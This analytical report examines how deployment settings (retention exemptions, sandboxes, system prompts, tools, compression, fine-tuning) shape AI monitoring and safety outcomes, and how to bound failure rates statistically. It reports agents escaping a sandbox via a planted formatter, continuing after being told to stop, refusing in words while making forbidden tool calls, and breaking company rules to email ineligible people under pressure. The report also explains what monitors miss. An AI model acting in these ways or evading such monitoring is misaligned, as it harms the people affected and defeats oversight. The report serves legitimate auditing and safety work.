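Eligible customers can apply for one of two exemptions. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves customer content out of the abuse logs but can still store it where a feature needs it, such as retrieving a response later. Zero data retention also keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, and it stops that storage for the main text services. The two exemptions therefore have much the same effect on spotting misuse. Customers with either exemption become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

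An administrator can turn the exemption off for a single project, so the setting can differ between projects, as it can on some Bedrock routes. OpenAI has to know each project's setting to apply it, so an auditor there could at least count the projects with each setting.

Zero data retention also has gaps that a customer might not expect. Saved conversations, batch jobs and some other features store data even when the setting is on. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them. Data sent to an outside tool is covered by the retention rules of the company that runs it, such as when a hospital's assistant looks up drug interactions on another firm's server.

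A British hospital that wants OpenAI to store its data in the United Kingdom must first get approval for one of the two exemptions. Choosing where to store data can therefore reduce what OpenAI can monitor, even if the hospital didn't consider misuse when it made the choice.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw an exemption for particular models and customers after written notice. Under what it calls Private Retention, it then keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no human reviews it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. Two banks with identical exemptions could therefore be subject to different rules for the same model.

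Anthropic's 30-day data retention requirement, introduced in June, covers its Mythos and Fable models but not the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. A hospital that switches from Fable to Opus may unintentionally change its monitoring.

According to The Indian Express, only a small group of approved Anthropic staff could read the retained data, and each review session was recorded in a log that the reviewers could not alter. An auditor at the developer can compare the reviewers' names in the log with the list of approved people.

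### Controls inside the customer's software

System instructions, tool permissions, the customer's own logs and human approval are mostly part of software that the customer writes. A customer that buys plain API access starts with none of them.

The bank sends its system prompt with each request, so under OpenAI's default terms a copy may stay in the abuse logs for up to 30 days. An auditor could in principle read it there, but the developer may not allow that. Anthropic, for example, withholds customer data even from the METR team that works on its premises. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no copy.

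Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on the user's own computer in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks that a program can reach. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default tool permissions for working on a software project. Commands can change most files in the project's folder and read most other files that the user can read, but they cannot reach any network. OpenAI allows this broad read access because ordinary programming tools would break without it, and concedes that files containing access keys may be readable as a result.

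Users and companies can change these permissions. A programmer who turns on network access so that Codex can download a package also makes it possible for those keys to leave the machine. An agent could also get around the default permissions. OpenAI gives the example of one that plants malicious code in a locally installed formatting tool, which the programmer's editor then runs outside the sandbox. An auditor at OpenAI can test the standard permissions, but would probably need the customer's help to find out which permissions a particular programmer was using.

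Some developers build approval steps into their own products. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents that have their own computers and work across the apps a user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), they come with rules the user can customise and a separate check before the agent acts. Plain API access includes nothing comparable, so the hospital's programmers have to build any approval step themselves.

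Model use can be recorded in the provider's abuse log and in the customer's own log, which is off by default on Bedrock. If a hospital has zero data retention with the provider and keeps no log of its own, there may be no record of what the model proposed before a prescription was issued.

### How the access route changes the division

The customer's access route determines how many of these controls the developer still operates. In its own application, such as ChatGPT, the developer trains the model and writes the software. Customers who use the API write the software themselves. A cloud reseller adds another company, which may monitor the traffic itself and not share it with the developer, as AWS does with Claude. Zero data retention is an arrangement added to one of these routes, but the table below gives it a column because it greatly affects what an auditor can see.

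Fine-tuning means training the model further on the customer's own examples. The tuned model may comply with requests that the standard model refused in the auditor's tests. Fine-tuning can also leave more evidence with the developer than ordinary use does. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention for fine-tuning jobs and stores the data from those jobs until the customer deletes it, so an auditor could in principle inspect the job and test the tuned model.

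A developer may also place a copy of the weights on computers reserved for one customer. The contract then determines who runs the filters and who may look at the traffic. If the customer's staff operate everything, the developer's auditor can confirm little more than which copy the developer delivered.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them, and the developer can't take them back. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but people with the necessary skills can remove those refusals with further training. People who run the downloaded model also don't need an account that the developer could monitor, limit or suspend.

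The letters in the table show who decides how each control is set (D for the developer, P for the cloud provider, C for the customer). The word after the letters shows whether an auditor working only at the developer could see the setting for a particular customer. "Partly" means the developer has an incomplete record or controls only one of several settings. The entries describe the usual arrangement. Those for hosted and open weights follow from who runs the computers, but a contract can change many of the others.

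| Control | Developer's own app | API, standard terms | API, zero data retention | Cloud reseller | Customer fine-tuning | Weights hosted for one customer | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release gating | D: yes | D: yes | D: yes | D, P: partly | D, C: partly | D: yes | D: yes |
| Identity checks and access tiers | D: yes | D, C: partly | D, C: partly | D, P, C: partly | D, C: partly | D, C: partly | None |
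| Trained refusals | D: yes | D: yes | D: yes | D: yes | D, C: partly | D, C: partly | C: no |
| Input and output classifiers | D: yes | D, C: partly | D, C: partly | P, C: no | D, C: partly | C: no | C: no |
| Account-level misuse monitoring | D: yes | D: yes | D: partly | P: no | D: yes | C: no | C: no |
| Data retention | D, C: yes | D, C: yes | D, C: yes | D, P, C: partly | D, C: yes | C: no | C: no |
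| Rate limits | D: yes | D, C: partly | D, C: partly | P, C: no | D, C: partly | C: no | C: no |
| System instructions | D, C: partly | C: partly | C: no | C: no | C: partly | C: no | C: no |
| Tool permissions | D, C: partly | C: partly | C: no | C: no | C: partly | C: no | C: no |
| Customer's own logging | D, C: partly | C: no | C: no | C: no | C: no | C: no | C: no |
| Human approval | D, C: partly | C: no | C: no | C: no | C: no | C: no | C: no |

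The controls that a developer's auditor can see best are mostly meant to prevent misuse of the model, and the auditor can't see the ones that catch the model's own mistakes before they do damage. The audit is therefore more useful to somebody who worries mainly about biological weapons than to a hospital, which is more likely to worry about a wrong dose. The hospital's most important safeguards are in the bottom rows of the table.

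### What single requests don't reveal

Under zero data retention, the developer's automated safeguards still check each request as it passes through. But the developer doesn't keep the content, so the safeguards can't use it when checking later requests.

Suppose a thief steals the bank's access key. On Monday the thief asks the model which programs usually run on a certain kind of server, on Tuesday about a known flaw in one of those programs, and on Wednesday for a script to test for the flaw. The bank's own security team might send any of these requests. Only the sequence, perhaps together with an unusual time of day, suggests an attack.

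A rough calculation shows that a monitor limited to single requests can miss a stolen account that would be detectable from many requests together. Suppose one account in 100,000 is stolen, and a thief is twice as likely as an honest user to send each of twenty requests. Seeing one request raises the probability that the account is stolen only to about one in 50,000, which is far too low to act on. If the twenty requests were independent pieces of evidence, seeing them all would multiply the odds by about a million, to roughly ten to one that the account was stolen. Evidence from real requests overlaps, so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

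In September, Anthropic reported such an attack on roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Help Net Security, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026). The problem can also arise when customers mean well. OpenAI mentions an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop, which a monitor may recognise only by connecting the instruction with the agent's later actions.

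This was Anthropic's reason for requiring 30 days of retention in June. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), many regulated firms accepted the argument but couldn't use the models because they would have had to notify their customers and rework contracts. The article adds that Anthropic never argued that detection requires 30 days in particular.

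In September, Anthropic announced a replacement for its June retention policy and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the replacement reached them, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. Some customers could apparently use these models without the retention that Anthropic had considered necessary three months earlier. An auditor who relied on the June policy would have been wrong about whether Anthropic retained those customers' data.

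### Monitoring without human readers

OpenAI previewed its own solution, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. It is meant to restore the ability to analyse requests together without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains the design.

In this version of "zero data retention", OpenAI doesn't keep the customer's prompts and responses, but the customer must keep them on infrastructure that it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The existing checks on single requests continue, and an automated system also examines related interactions together. If the system finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI learns only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to take action against the account.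 The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to share content with OpenAI to contest the decision.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and share a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. By 23 November, OpenAI's documentation listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as an option for customers and referred them to an appendix of the white paper. OpenAI therefore seems to have acted on both plans, but this evidence doesn't establish when it released the paper or how many customers use the system. Customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. A bank that has only ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't get the new monitoring automatically, so an assessor should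 ask which of the two arrangements it has.

The Indian Express noted in August that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would handle false alarms. OpenAI's staff can't look at the content to check whether an alert is right, so they depend on the customer to tell them. That should work well if the customer is the victim, as with the stolen key. If the customer is the culprit, it receives the full alert and can learn what triggered it, while OpenAI has to decide what to do knowing only the alert's category and severity.

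In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. Updates matter particularly to auditors because their findings about one version of the monitoring software may not hold for the next. Tetali mentions remote attestation, which lets a computer prove to outsiders which software it is running. An auditor could use it to check the monitor without seeing any customer's data.

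Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in late November and works similarly. Customers who use Mythos and Fable must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the stored data and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds something. Anthropic can't open the related data. On Bedrock, AWS operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security.

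The customer also has to provide people to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security points out. If the bank sends them to a mailbox that nobody reads, Anthropic's software can work as designed while the thief carries on, unless Anthropic acts on its own alert. An auditor at Anthropic could presumably find out that the bank had enrolled and how many alerts it had caused, but could not see whether anyone at the bank had responded or which attacks the software had missed.

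OpenAI has begun a closed test of Private Inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. If customers adopt it widely, auditors at OpenAI will have to judge monitoring largely by examining the software and running their own trials.

### OpenAI's claim about "most" deployments

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI writes that its monitoring now reaches "most internal and external deployment settings" of its most advanced models. Within the company, that covers every deployment in which a model can use tools. In that statement, OpenAI does not commit to monitoring every customer deployment of any particular kind, even those in which a model can order drugs or move money.

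"Most" is also hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. If it monitored nine out of ten kinds of deployment and the tenth carried half the traffic, it would be monitoring most kinds of deployment but only half the requests. "Monitor" could mean checking single requests, looking for patterns across them, or both. The sentence doesn't list any exceptions, though the obvious candidates are accounts with ordinary zero data retention and models on other companies' clouds.

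Customers also can't assume that OpenAI monitors them as closely as it monitors its own staff. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of internal monitoring. Probes of the activity inside the model come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and further automated investigation, and then people respond. The post covers outside use of Astra in a separate section.

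The first assignments of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI don't extend to customers' sites, so none of them has to ask what "most" leaves out. An assessor who did would want a list of the external settings, showing the share of traffic in each and the kind of monitoring OpenAI applies. The bank could then look up the monitoring for its own combination of model, access route and retention setting.

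## Evidence that configuration changes safety outcomes

The bank's settings matter to an assessor only if changing them changes what goes wrong. Researchers can test this by keeping the model the same, changing one setting and counting the failures. Several studies from 2026 do roughly this and find the clearest effects in agents, meaning models that work through a task by calling tools. The results are more mixed for chat systems and small models.

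### An agent that nobody had told the rules

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, no security team and a compliance consultant who came in two days a month. The firm's agent, which ran on deepseek-chat, had to email quarterly performance updates to clients. It could search 415 invented contact records, look up portfolios, open documents and send emails, which only went into a log.

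The agent was supposed to write only to current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main version of the data, 14 of the 415 contacts met all three conditions. Hong Kong law makes it an offence to use personal data for marketing without consent, punishable by up to three years in prison.

Voroshilov wrote two system prompts. The first gave the task and the three conditions in a single sentence. The second described the agent only as helping the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. Voroshilov argues that small firms often deploy agents with prompts like the second, because a compliance officer knows the rules but nobody writes them into the prompt.

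Whenever the agent reported it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. The manager sent up to six such messages, and in one demanded "a serious number by end of day". None of the messages named an ineligible group or gave permission to contact one. If the agent asked whether to include somebody, the manager left the decision to the agent.

| Instructions | Manager's messages | Added controls | Runs with too wide a search | Runs with emails to ineligible people |
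|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | None | None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Conditions stated | Three | None | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Conditions stated | Six | None | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | Six | None | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | Six | All four | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | Six | All except the restricted search | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | Six | Log and pre-send check only | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

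After six messages, the agent had emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the conditions stated and in 13 of 15 without them. With only 15 runs in each group, the underlying rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 11% to 52% with the conditions and 62% to 96% without them. But if stating the conditions made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance in only about one in 400 such experiments.

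The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 2 of 15, which comes from the runs in which the manager sent only three messages. Voroshilov tested the vague prompt only with six messages, so the fair comparison is 4 with 13. Between 2 and 13, the amount of pressure differs as well as the instructions.

The abstract also overstates how many people had not consented. It says that 94% of the 220 people the agent wrote to in the worst run had no demonstrable marketing consent, but the paper's appendix shows that 131 lacked consent, or 60%. The 94% includes everyone who was ineligible for any reason, such as not being a current client.

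#### Searching and sending

Voroshilov counted a query-stage violation when the agent searched for contacts without applying one of the three conditions, and an action-stage violation when it emailed people whom only that wider search could have found.

When repeatedly pressed to reach more people, the agent widened its search in every run, whichever instructions it had. Even when the instructions stated the eligibility conditions, its searches let in up to 213 ineligible contacts, but in most runs these rules stopped it from writing to any of them.

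An assessor who read only the sent emails would have seen none of the searching. The emails looked fine, with the right returns and benchmark and a polite closing, but they went to the wrong recipients.

These counts leave out errors that came from the firm's own records, which better instructions would not have fixed. Even when nobody put pressure on it, the agent wrote to between one and five people per run whose eligibility the firm could not have proved, because duplicate records contradicted each other.

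The records also influenced which rule the agent broke. In the main version of the data, it dropped the requirement that recipients be professional investors, which raised contacts from 14 to 94. In another version, dropping that requirement would have produced only 19 contacts, and the agent dropped the consent requirement in all 15 runs, which produced 140. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition requires the smallest sacrifice for the number of contacts gained. This doesn't quite fit the main version, where dropping consent would also have produced 140 contacts but the agent chose the option that produced 94. Still, two firms with the same agent and instructions could break different rules because they keep different records.

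#### The four added controls

Voroshilov then added four controls to the set-up with the vague prompt:

- The software repeated the authorised task, with its conditions, in every turn.
- The search tool refused any query that left out a condition.
- A log compared what the agent was authorised to do with what it did.
- A check before each email refused ineligible recipients.

With all four in place, the agent never searched too widely or wrote to anyone ineligible, and it still reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of 15 runs.

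Voroshilov removed some of the controls to see which ones mattered (an ablation). Without the restricted search, the agent searched too widely in 11 runs but never tried to email the extra people. With only the log and the pre-send check, it tried to email ineligible people 2 to 12 times per run. The check stopped every attempt, but these runs took about twice as many steps as runs with all four controls, and in two of them the agent reached nobody.

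Voroshilov says that each control is sufficient by itself, but the experiment doesn't show this for all four. It never tested the restricted search without the other three controls. It never tested the repeated task description without the pre-send check either, although the check had nothing to block in those runs, which suggests that the description was enough. The log changed no behaviour, as Voroshilov acknowledges. The evidence is strongest for the pre-send check, because it worked even when the agent was trying to get emails out. It is also the control most like the hospital's approval step, since both sit outside the model and don't depend on its cooperation.

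#### How much weight the experiment can bear

Voroshilov designed, ran and scored this experiment alone, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. The experiment covers one invented firm and one task. Voroshilov tried a second model, GPT-4o, only twice and only with the vague prompt. Both runs hit a limit on the number of steps, and by then one agent had written to 28 ineligible people. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, and a newer one might infer the rules on its own. Voroshilov calls the result an existence proof and doesn't claim to know how often real firms have this problem.

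The simulation software also had faults that changed how the agent behaved. In early runs, a misspelled filter made the search return all 415 contacts, but the agent treated the results as filtered. Another fault limited a wider search to the 50 most eligible contacts, so the agent could not have emailed the ineligible ones. Voroshilov found this second fault by looking for ways the software might be protecting the agent from failure, rather than through a failed test, and discarded 51 runs in all.

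### Instructions and tools in other agents

Larger experiments with other models support the result of that one author's simulation, which would be thin evidence on its own. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated jobs in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. They ended the system prompt with a reminder to check that an action was authorised, encouragement to call tools proactively, or nothing extra. The share of runs in which a model avoided all forbidden tool calls varied between these endings by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. A few sentences from the deployer can therefore affect safety far more with one model than with another.

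Models sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such cases even with the safety reminder in place. A hospital that checked only its assistant's written answers would record these as refusals.

They also tested software that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from what the tools return. It reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls as often as they did without it. As in Voroshilov's experiment, the protection came from the block, not from a change in the models' behaviour.

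Parts of the test design may overstate the danger in ordinary use. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, so a model that looked at a record and then declined to go further would still have failed. Cartagena and Teixeira also used a blocking library that Cartagena had developed.

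Giving a model tools can itself change which requests it refuses. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to five open-weight models, first in plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The lowest figure, for Command R, offers limited reassurance because the model seldom used its tools on harmful requests, and every call it did make on them was unsafe.

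Safety wording in the system prompt helped some of these models much more than others. It cut the share of refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. Encouraging tool use nearly doubled the share for Mistral but lowered it for three other models, including Llama, where it fell from 37% to 25%. In the main comparison, Gupta and colleagues also reworded the requests to mention the tools, so the results can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording.

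Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the steps better. They kept each harmful request the same for eight open-weight models and changed what surrounded it:

1. Instructions written for an agent, with no tools available, made little difference to how often the models refused.
2. When the relevant tools were visible, all eight models refused less often, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in words.
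3. An explicit instruction to carry out the request lowered refusals further, to between 16 and 84 percentage points below ordinary chat. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 94% of requests to refusing 10%.

However, a second model judged the answers in the conditions without tools, while a program looked for tool calls in the others, so the scoring method changed at the same step where refusals began to fall. That change could explain part of the drop, though probably not all 84 points.

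All these experiments used simulated tools. Voroshilov's agent harmed nobody because its email tool wrote to a log, but with a working one the same behaviour would have reached 220 people. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows what can happen when a test is not sealed off. Lowering a model's safeguards for a test affects what an agent will attempt, but the agent can reach others only through the test environment's outside connections. A single incident can't show how much the safeguards and the connections each matter, because there is no matching run to compare it with.

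### Chat systems

A system that only answers questions has fewer ways to do damage, and researchers have found less consistent effects in such systems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 60,112 scored answers from six leading models from February 2026. The questions tested for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several copies.

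Two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by 0.8 points each. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent, so these results are evidence that the two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a question into parts and then merges the answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points. This seems to be because the splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the copies of the model were answering a different kind of question.

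The averages are of limited use to a customer who runs only one model. On the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras worked alone and built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the work. The results don't contradict the findings on agents, because the questions measured what a model says, not what it does with a tool.

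Gringras found that the form of a question mattered more than the scaffold did. Changing questions from multiple-choice to open-ended moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on several of the tests. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar problem with the models used to judge answers. The measured rate of harmful answers from the same model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's instructions. If the bank tests two filters with different judges and finds a five-point gap, it has therefore learned very little about the filters.

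#### Websites, voice and hosting

Whether a model refuses a request can depend on whether it is accessed on the web or through the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how models assess pseudo-science, asked several models to score a prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web but gave the same score every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat showed the opposite pattern, refusing only through the API, in 6 of 20 runs in one round of tests and 3 of 20 in the next. The refusals disappeared in later versions of both models.

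In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four companies' text and voice chat apps the story of a distressed person who had been hurt in a quarrel, and counted how many of 30 responses told the person to get medical care. Every company's text app did so in all 30. In the voice apps, the number fell to 25 each for Claude and Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. Spoken answers were mostly shorter, but length doesn't fully explain the drop, because GPT's spoken answers were about as long as its written ones.

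Lee and colleagues also tested API access, where every response recommended medical care but none asked whether the person was safe. That comparison is weaker because the API and the apps ran different models. The study also used only one story. Even so, a hospital that tests its assistant by typing has not tested the responses patients will get when they use it by telephone.

Evidence about hosting is scarce. Open-weight models can be compared across hosts because several companies can run the same weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts differed in speed, request handling and the amount of text they accept, by enough to change how an application performs. These are differences in service rather than safety, although hosts also make their own choices about safety filters and model compression.

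One direct test found that serving software had little effect on refusals. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) ran the same 12-billion-weight Gemma model on two sets of serving software, and the results were within 10 points of each other in every comparison. The study examined how attaching an image changes refusals, and this model reacted to images much less than the others did. That left little for the serving software to change, so a more sensitive model might have shown a difference.

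### Small models

Small models, which suit deployers who want to run AI on their own computers or on people's phones, can be erratic even when nobody has deliberately changed anything. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models with 7 to 12 billion weights gave highly unstable responses to between 6.7% and 12.0% of harmful prompts when researchers varied the random numbers and the degree of randomness used to generate the answer. A deployer who tries each prompt once before and after a change will see some answers flip by chance.

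#### The version that outsiders can ship

Apple lets outside developers build its on-device language model, which has about 3 billion weights, into their apps. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the plain version these developers get. It points out that Apple's published benchmarks describe a version with a task-specific add-on that Apple doesn't offer them.

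When a question rested on a false premise, for example by asking about something that doesn't exist, the model confidently made up an answer 69% of the time. It also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, while three similar small models refused none. Pandey and colleagues could not test the version with the add-on, so the audit doesn't show whether that version is better. But an auditor who had confirmed Apple's published figures would have confirmed them for a configuration that no outside developer can use. The exact configuration Pandey and colleagues tested is also uncertain, because their logs don't record which version of the operating system the model came with.

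Pandey and colleagues also tried two changes that a developer could make. The first was to use Apple's more permissive filter setting to reduce needless refusals, which changed the outcome for one text out of 304. The second was to ask the model each question five times and withhold the answer if the five disagreed. This cut confident inventions on false-premise questions from 75% to under 3%. On ordinary factual questions, the share of answers that were right rose from 43% to 83%, but the app answered only 28% of the questions.

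#### Compressed copies

To fit a model on a phone or a cheaper server, people often store each weight less precisely, which is called quantization. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of 16 values. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared such copies with the originals for three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, with the main tests registered in advance.

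The copies changed in different directions. The original Llama 3.2 complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so the drop wasn't due to the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen 2.5 became less safe in a different test, where Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. An automated judge rated the copy's continuations harmful 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. Kaya's own labels suggested a larger increase of 19 points, with a wide margin of error. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

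Copies with 8 bits per weight changed some individual answers but left the overall rates about the same. The effect doesn't depend only on the number of bits, though, since another 4-bit format changed neither Llama nor Qwen 2.5. Kaya also added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors, and on average these had almost no effect, so the particular pattern of rounding seems to matter. If a host tells the bank only that it uses "a 4-bit version", the bank doesn't know whether that version refuses what the original refused.

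#### Fine-tuned copies

Deployers can also download a model that somebody else has fine-tuned, often without knowing exactly how. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public fine-tuned versions of two small models on 15 benchmarks and compared them with the originals. On average, the versions of Llama 3.2 1B scored 4.9 points worse on safety than the original, while the versions of Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.7 points better.

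The Llama average overstates the loss in safety because Han and Takahashi counted the raw base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, as a fine-tuned version. It had the worst safety score of the group, 17 points below the original, and without it the average loss is about 3 points. The sample also isn't random, since it favours well-documented models and includes some that people had deliberately made unsafe. They were mainly interested in a repair that a deployer can apply without retraining, which raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points.

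For a deployer, the spread within each group matters more than the average. One Llama version lost 14 points on safety and another gained 6. A model's description wasn't a reliable guide to the change. A Qwen version tuned for coding lost 13 points, while a Llama version altered to remove its refusals lost only 2.

A higher safety score can also come with more refusals of harmless requests. A Qwen version tuned for calling functions gained 18 points on safety but lost 30 points on accepting harmless requests. A hospital that looked only at the safety score might choose this version and then find that it refuses ordinary questions from its doctors.

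## How far a test result carries from one configuration to another

If instructions, tools and compression can all change how often a model fails, a test result strictly speaking applies only to the configuration tested. Nobody can test every configuration, so auditors and customers constantly apply results from one to another. Simple arithmetic shows how much they assume when they do this.

### The arithmetic of overall risk

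Let r(c) be the failure rate in configuration c, meaning the proportion of requests on which something unsafe happens, and let w(c) be that configuration's share of all use. The overall risk R is the average of the failure rates, weighted by use:

R = Σ w(c) · r(c)

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use the same sum for systems that shut down nuclear reactors, with types of emergency as the classes instead of configurations.

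A model's overall failure rate depends on how much it is used in each configuration as well as on its failure rate in each. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true figure is 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but their samples didn't match the real proportions. Two auditors who tested a model in the same two configurations could also get different results if they ran different proportions of their tests in each.

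An audit of one configuration limits only one term of the sum. In an invented example, plain chat makes up 60% of a model's use, chat with web search 30%, and everything else 10%. An auditor runs 3,000 independent trials in plain chat and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)^3000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that plain chat fails on at most about one request in 1,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

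The auditor knows nothing about the other 40% of use. In the worst case, every request there fails:

R ≤ 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 100% ≈ 40%

The auditor then runs 300 trials with web search, again without a failure, which gives a bound of 1% for that configuration:

R ≤ 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.4%

Ten of those 10.4 percentage points come from the untested tenth. Thirty clean trials drawn at random from that tenth would lower the total to about 1.4%, while a million more trials in plain chat would lower it by at most 0.06 points. An auditor with a limited budget should usually spend it on untested configurations.

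The auditor can claim only 90% confidence in the 10.4% figure, rather than 95%, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. With ten separately tested configurations, the guaranteed confidence would fall to 50%. Assessors can avoid much of this loss by treating the trials as one experiment. Bishop and Povyakalo's method, applied to the same numbers, gives about 10.3% with 95% confidence.

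The 40% is a worst case, not a forecast. It assumes that the untested tenth fails every time, which nobody expects, but the tests alone cannot justify a lower figure. Anyone who quotes a lower figure is relying on something else, such as experience with similar systems. That may be reasonable, but they should write down the reason so that somebody can check it.

R is also the wrong number for a single customer such as the hospital, which needs a bound on its own r(c). If the hospital accounts for a hundred-thousandth of the model's use, its assistant could fail on every request and raise R by only 0.001 percentage points.

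### What a clean run takes for granted

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, attaches to this kind of calculation. Among other things, the tests must have the same mix of demands as real use, the trials must be independent, and the testers must be able to detect any failure. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, engineers put the reactor's shutdown computer through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. They could meet the conditions fairly well, because the computer restarts from the same state each time and engineers can easily tell whether the reactor would have shut down.

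AI systems make all of this harder, for example when the mix of demands changes. In a numerical example of Bishop and Povyakalo's, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, but only six of the tests concern the rarest class. While real use matches the tests, the bound is 0.1%. If a tenth of all use moves to the rare class, the bound rises to 4%, even though the system hasn't changed. Running 300 extra tests of the rare class beforehand would have kept the bound near 0.2%. A hospital could face the same problem if it tested its assistant mainly on adults' discharge letters and the children's ward then started using it.

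The bound a test supports depends on how reliably failures are detected. If an automated judge detects only half of the unsafe answers, a run of 3,000 answers with none flagged supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of unsafe answers, not 0.1%. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for people who review drug studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting that they found none.

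Trials also tend to be less independent than they look. An auditor who rewords ten prompts 300 times each has 3,000 trials but probably much less information than from 3,000 unrelated prompts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assessors can account for their doubts about independence in a conservative bound. The same number of tests would then presumably support a weaker claim.

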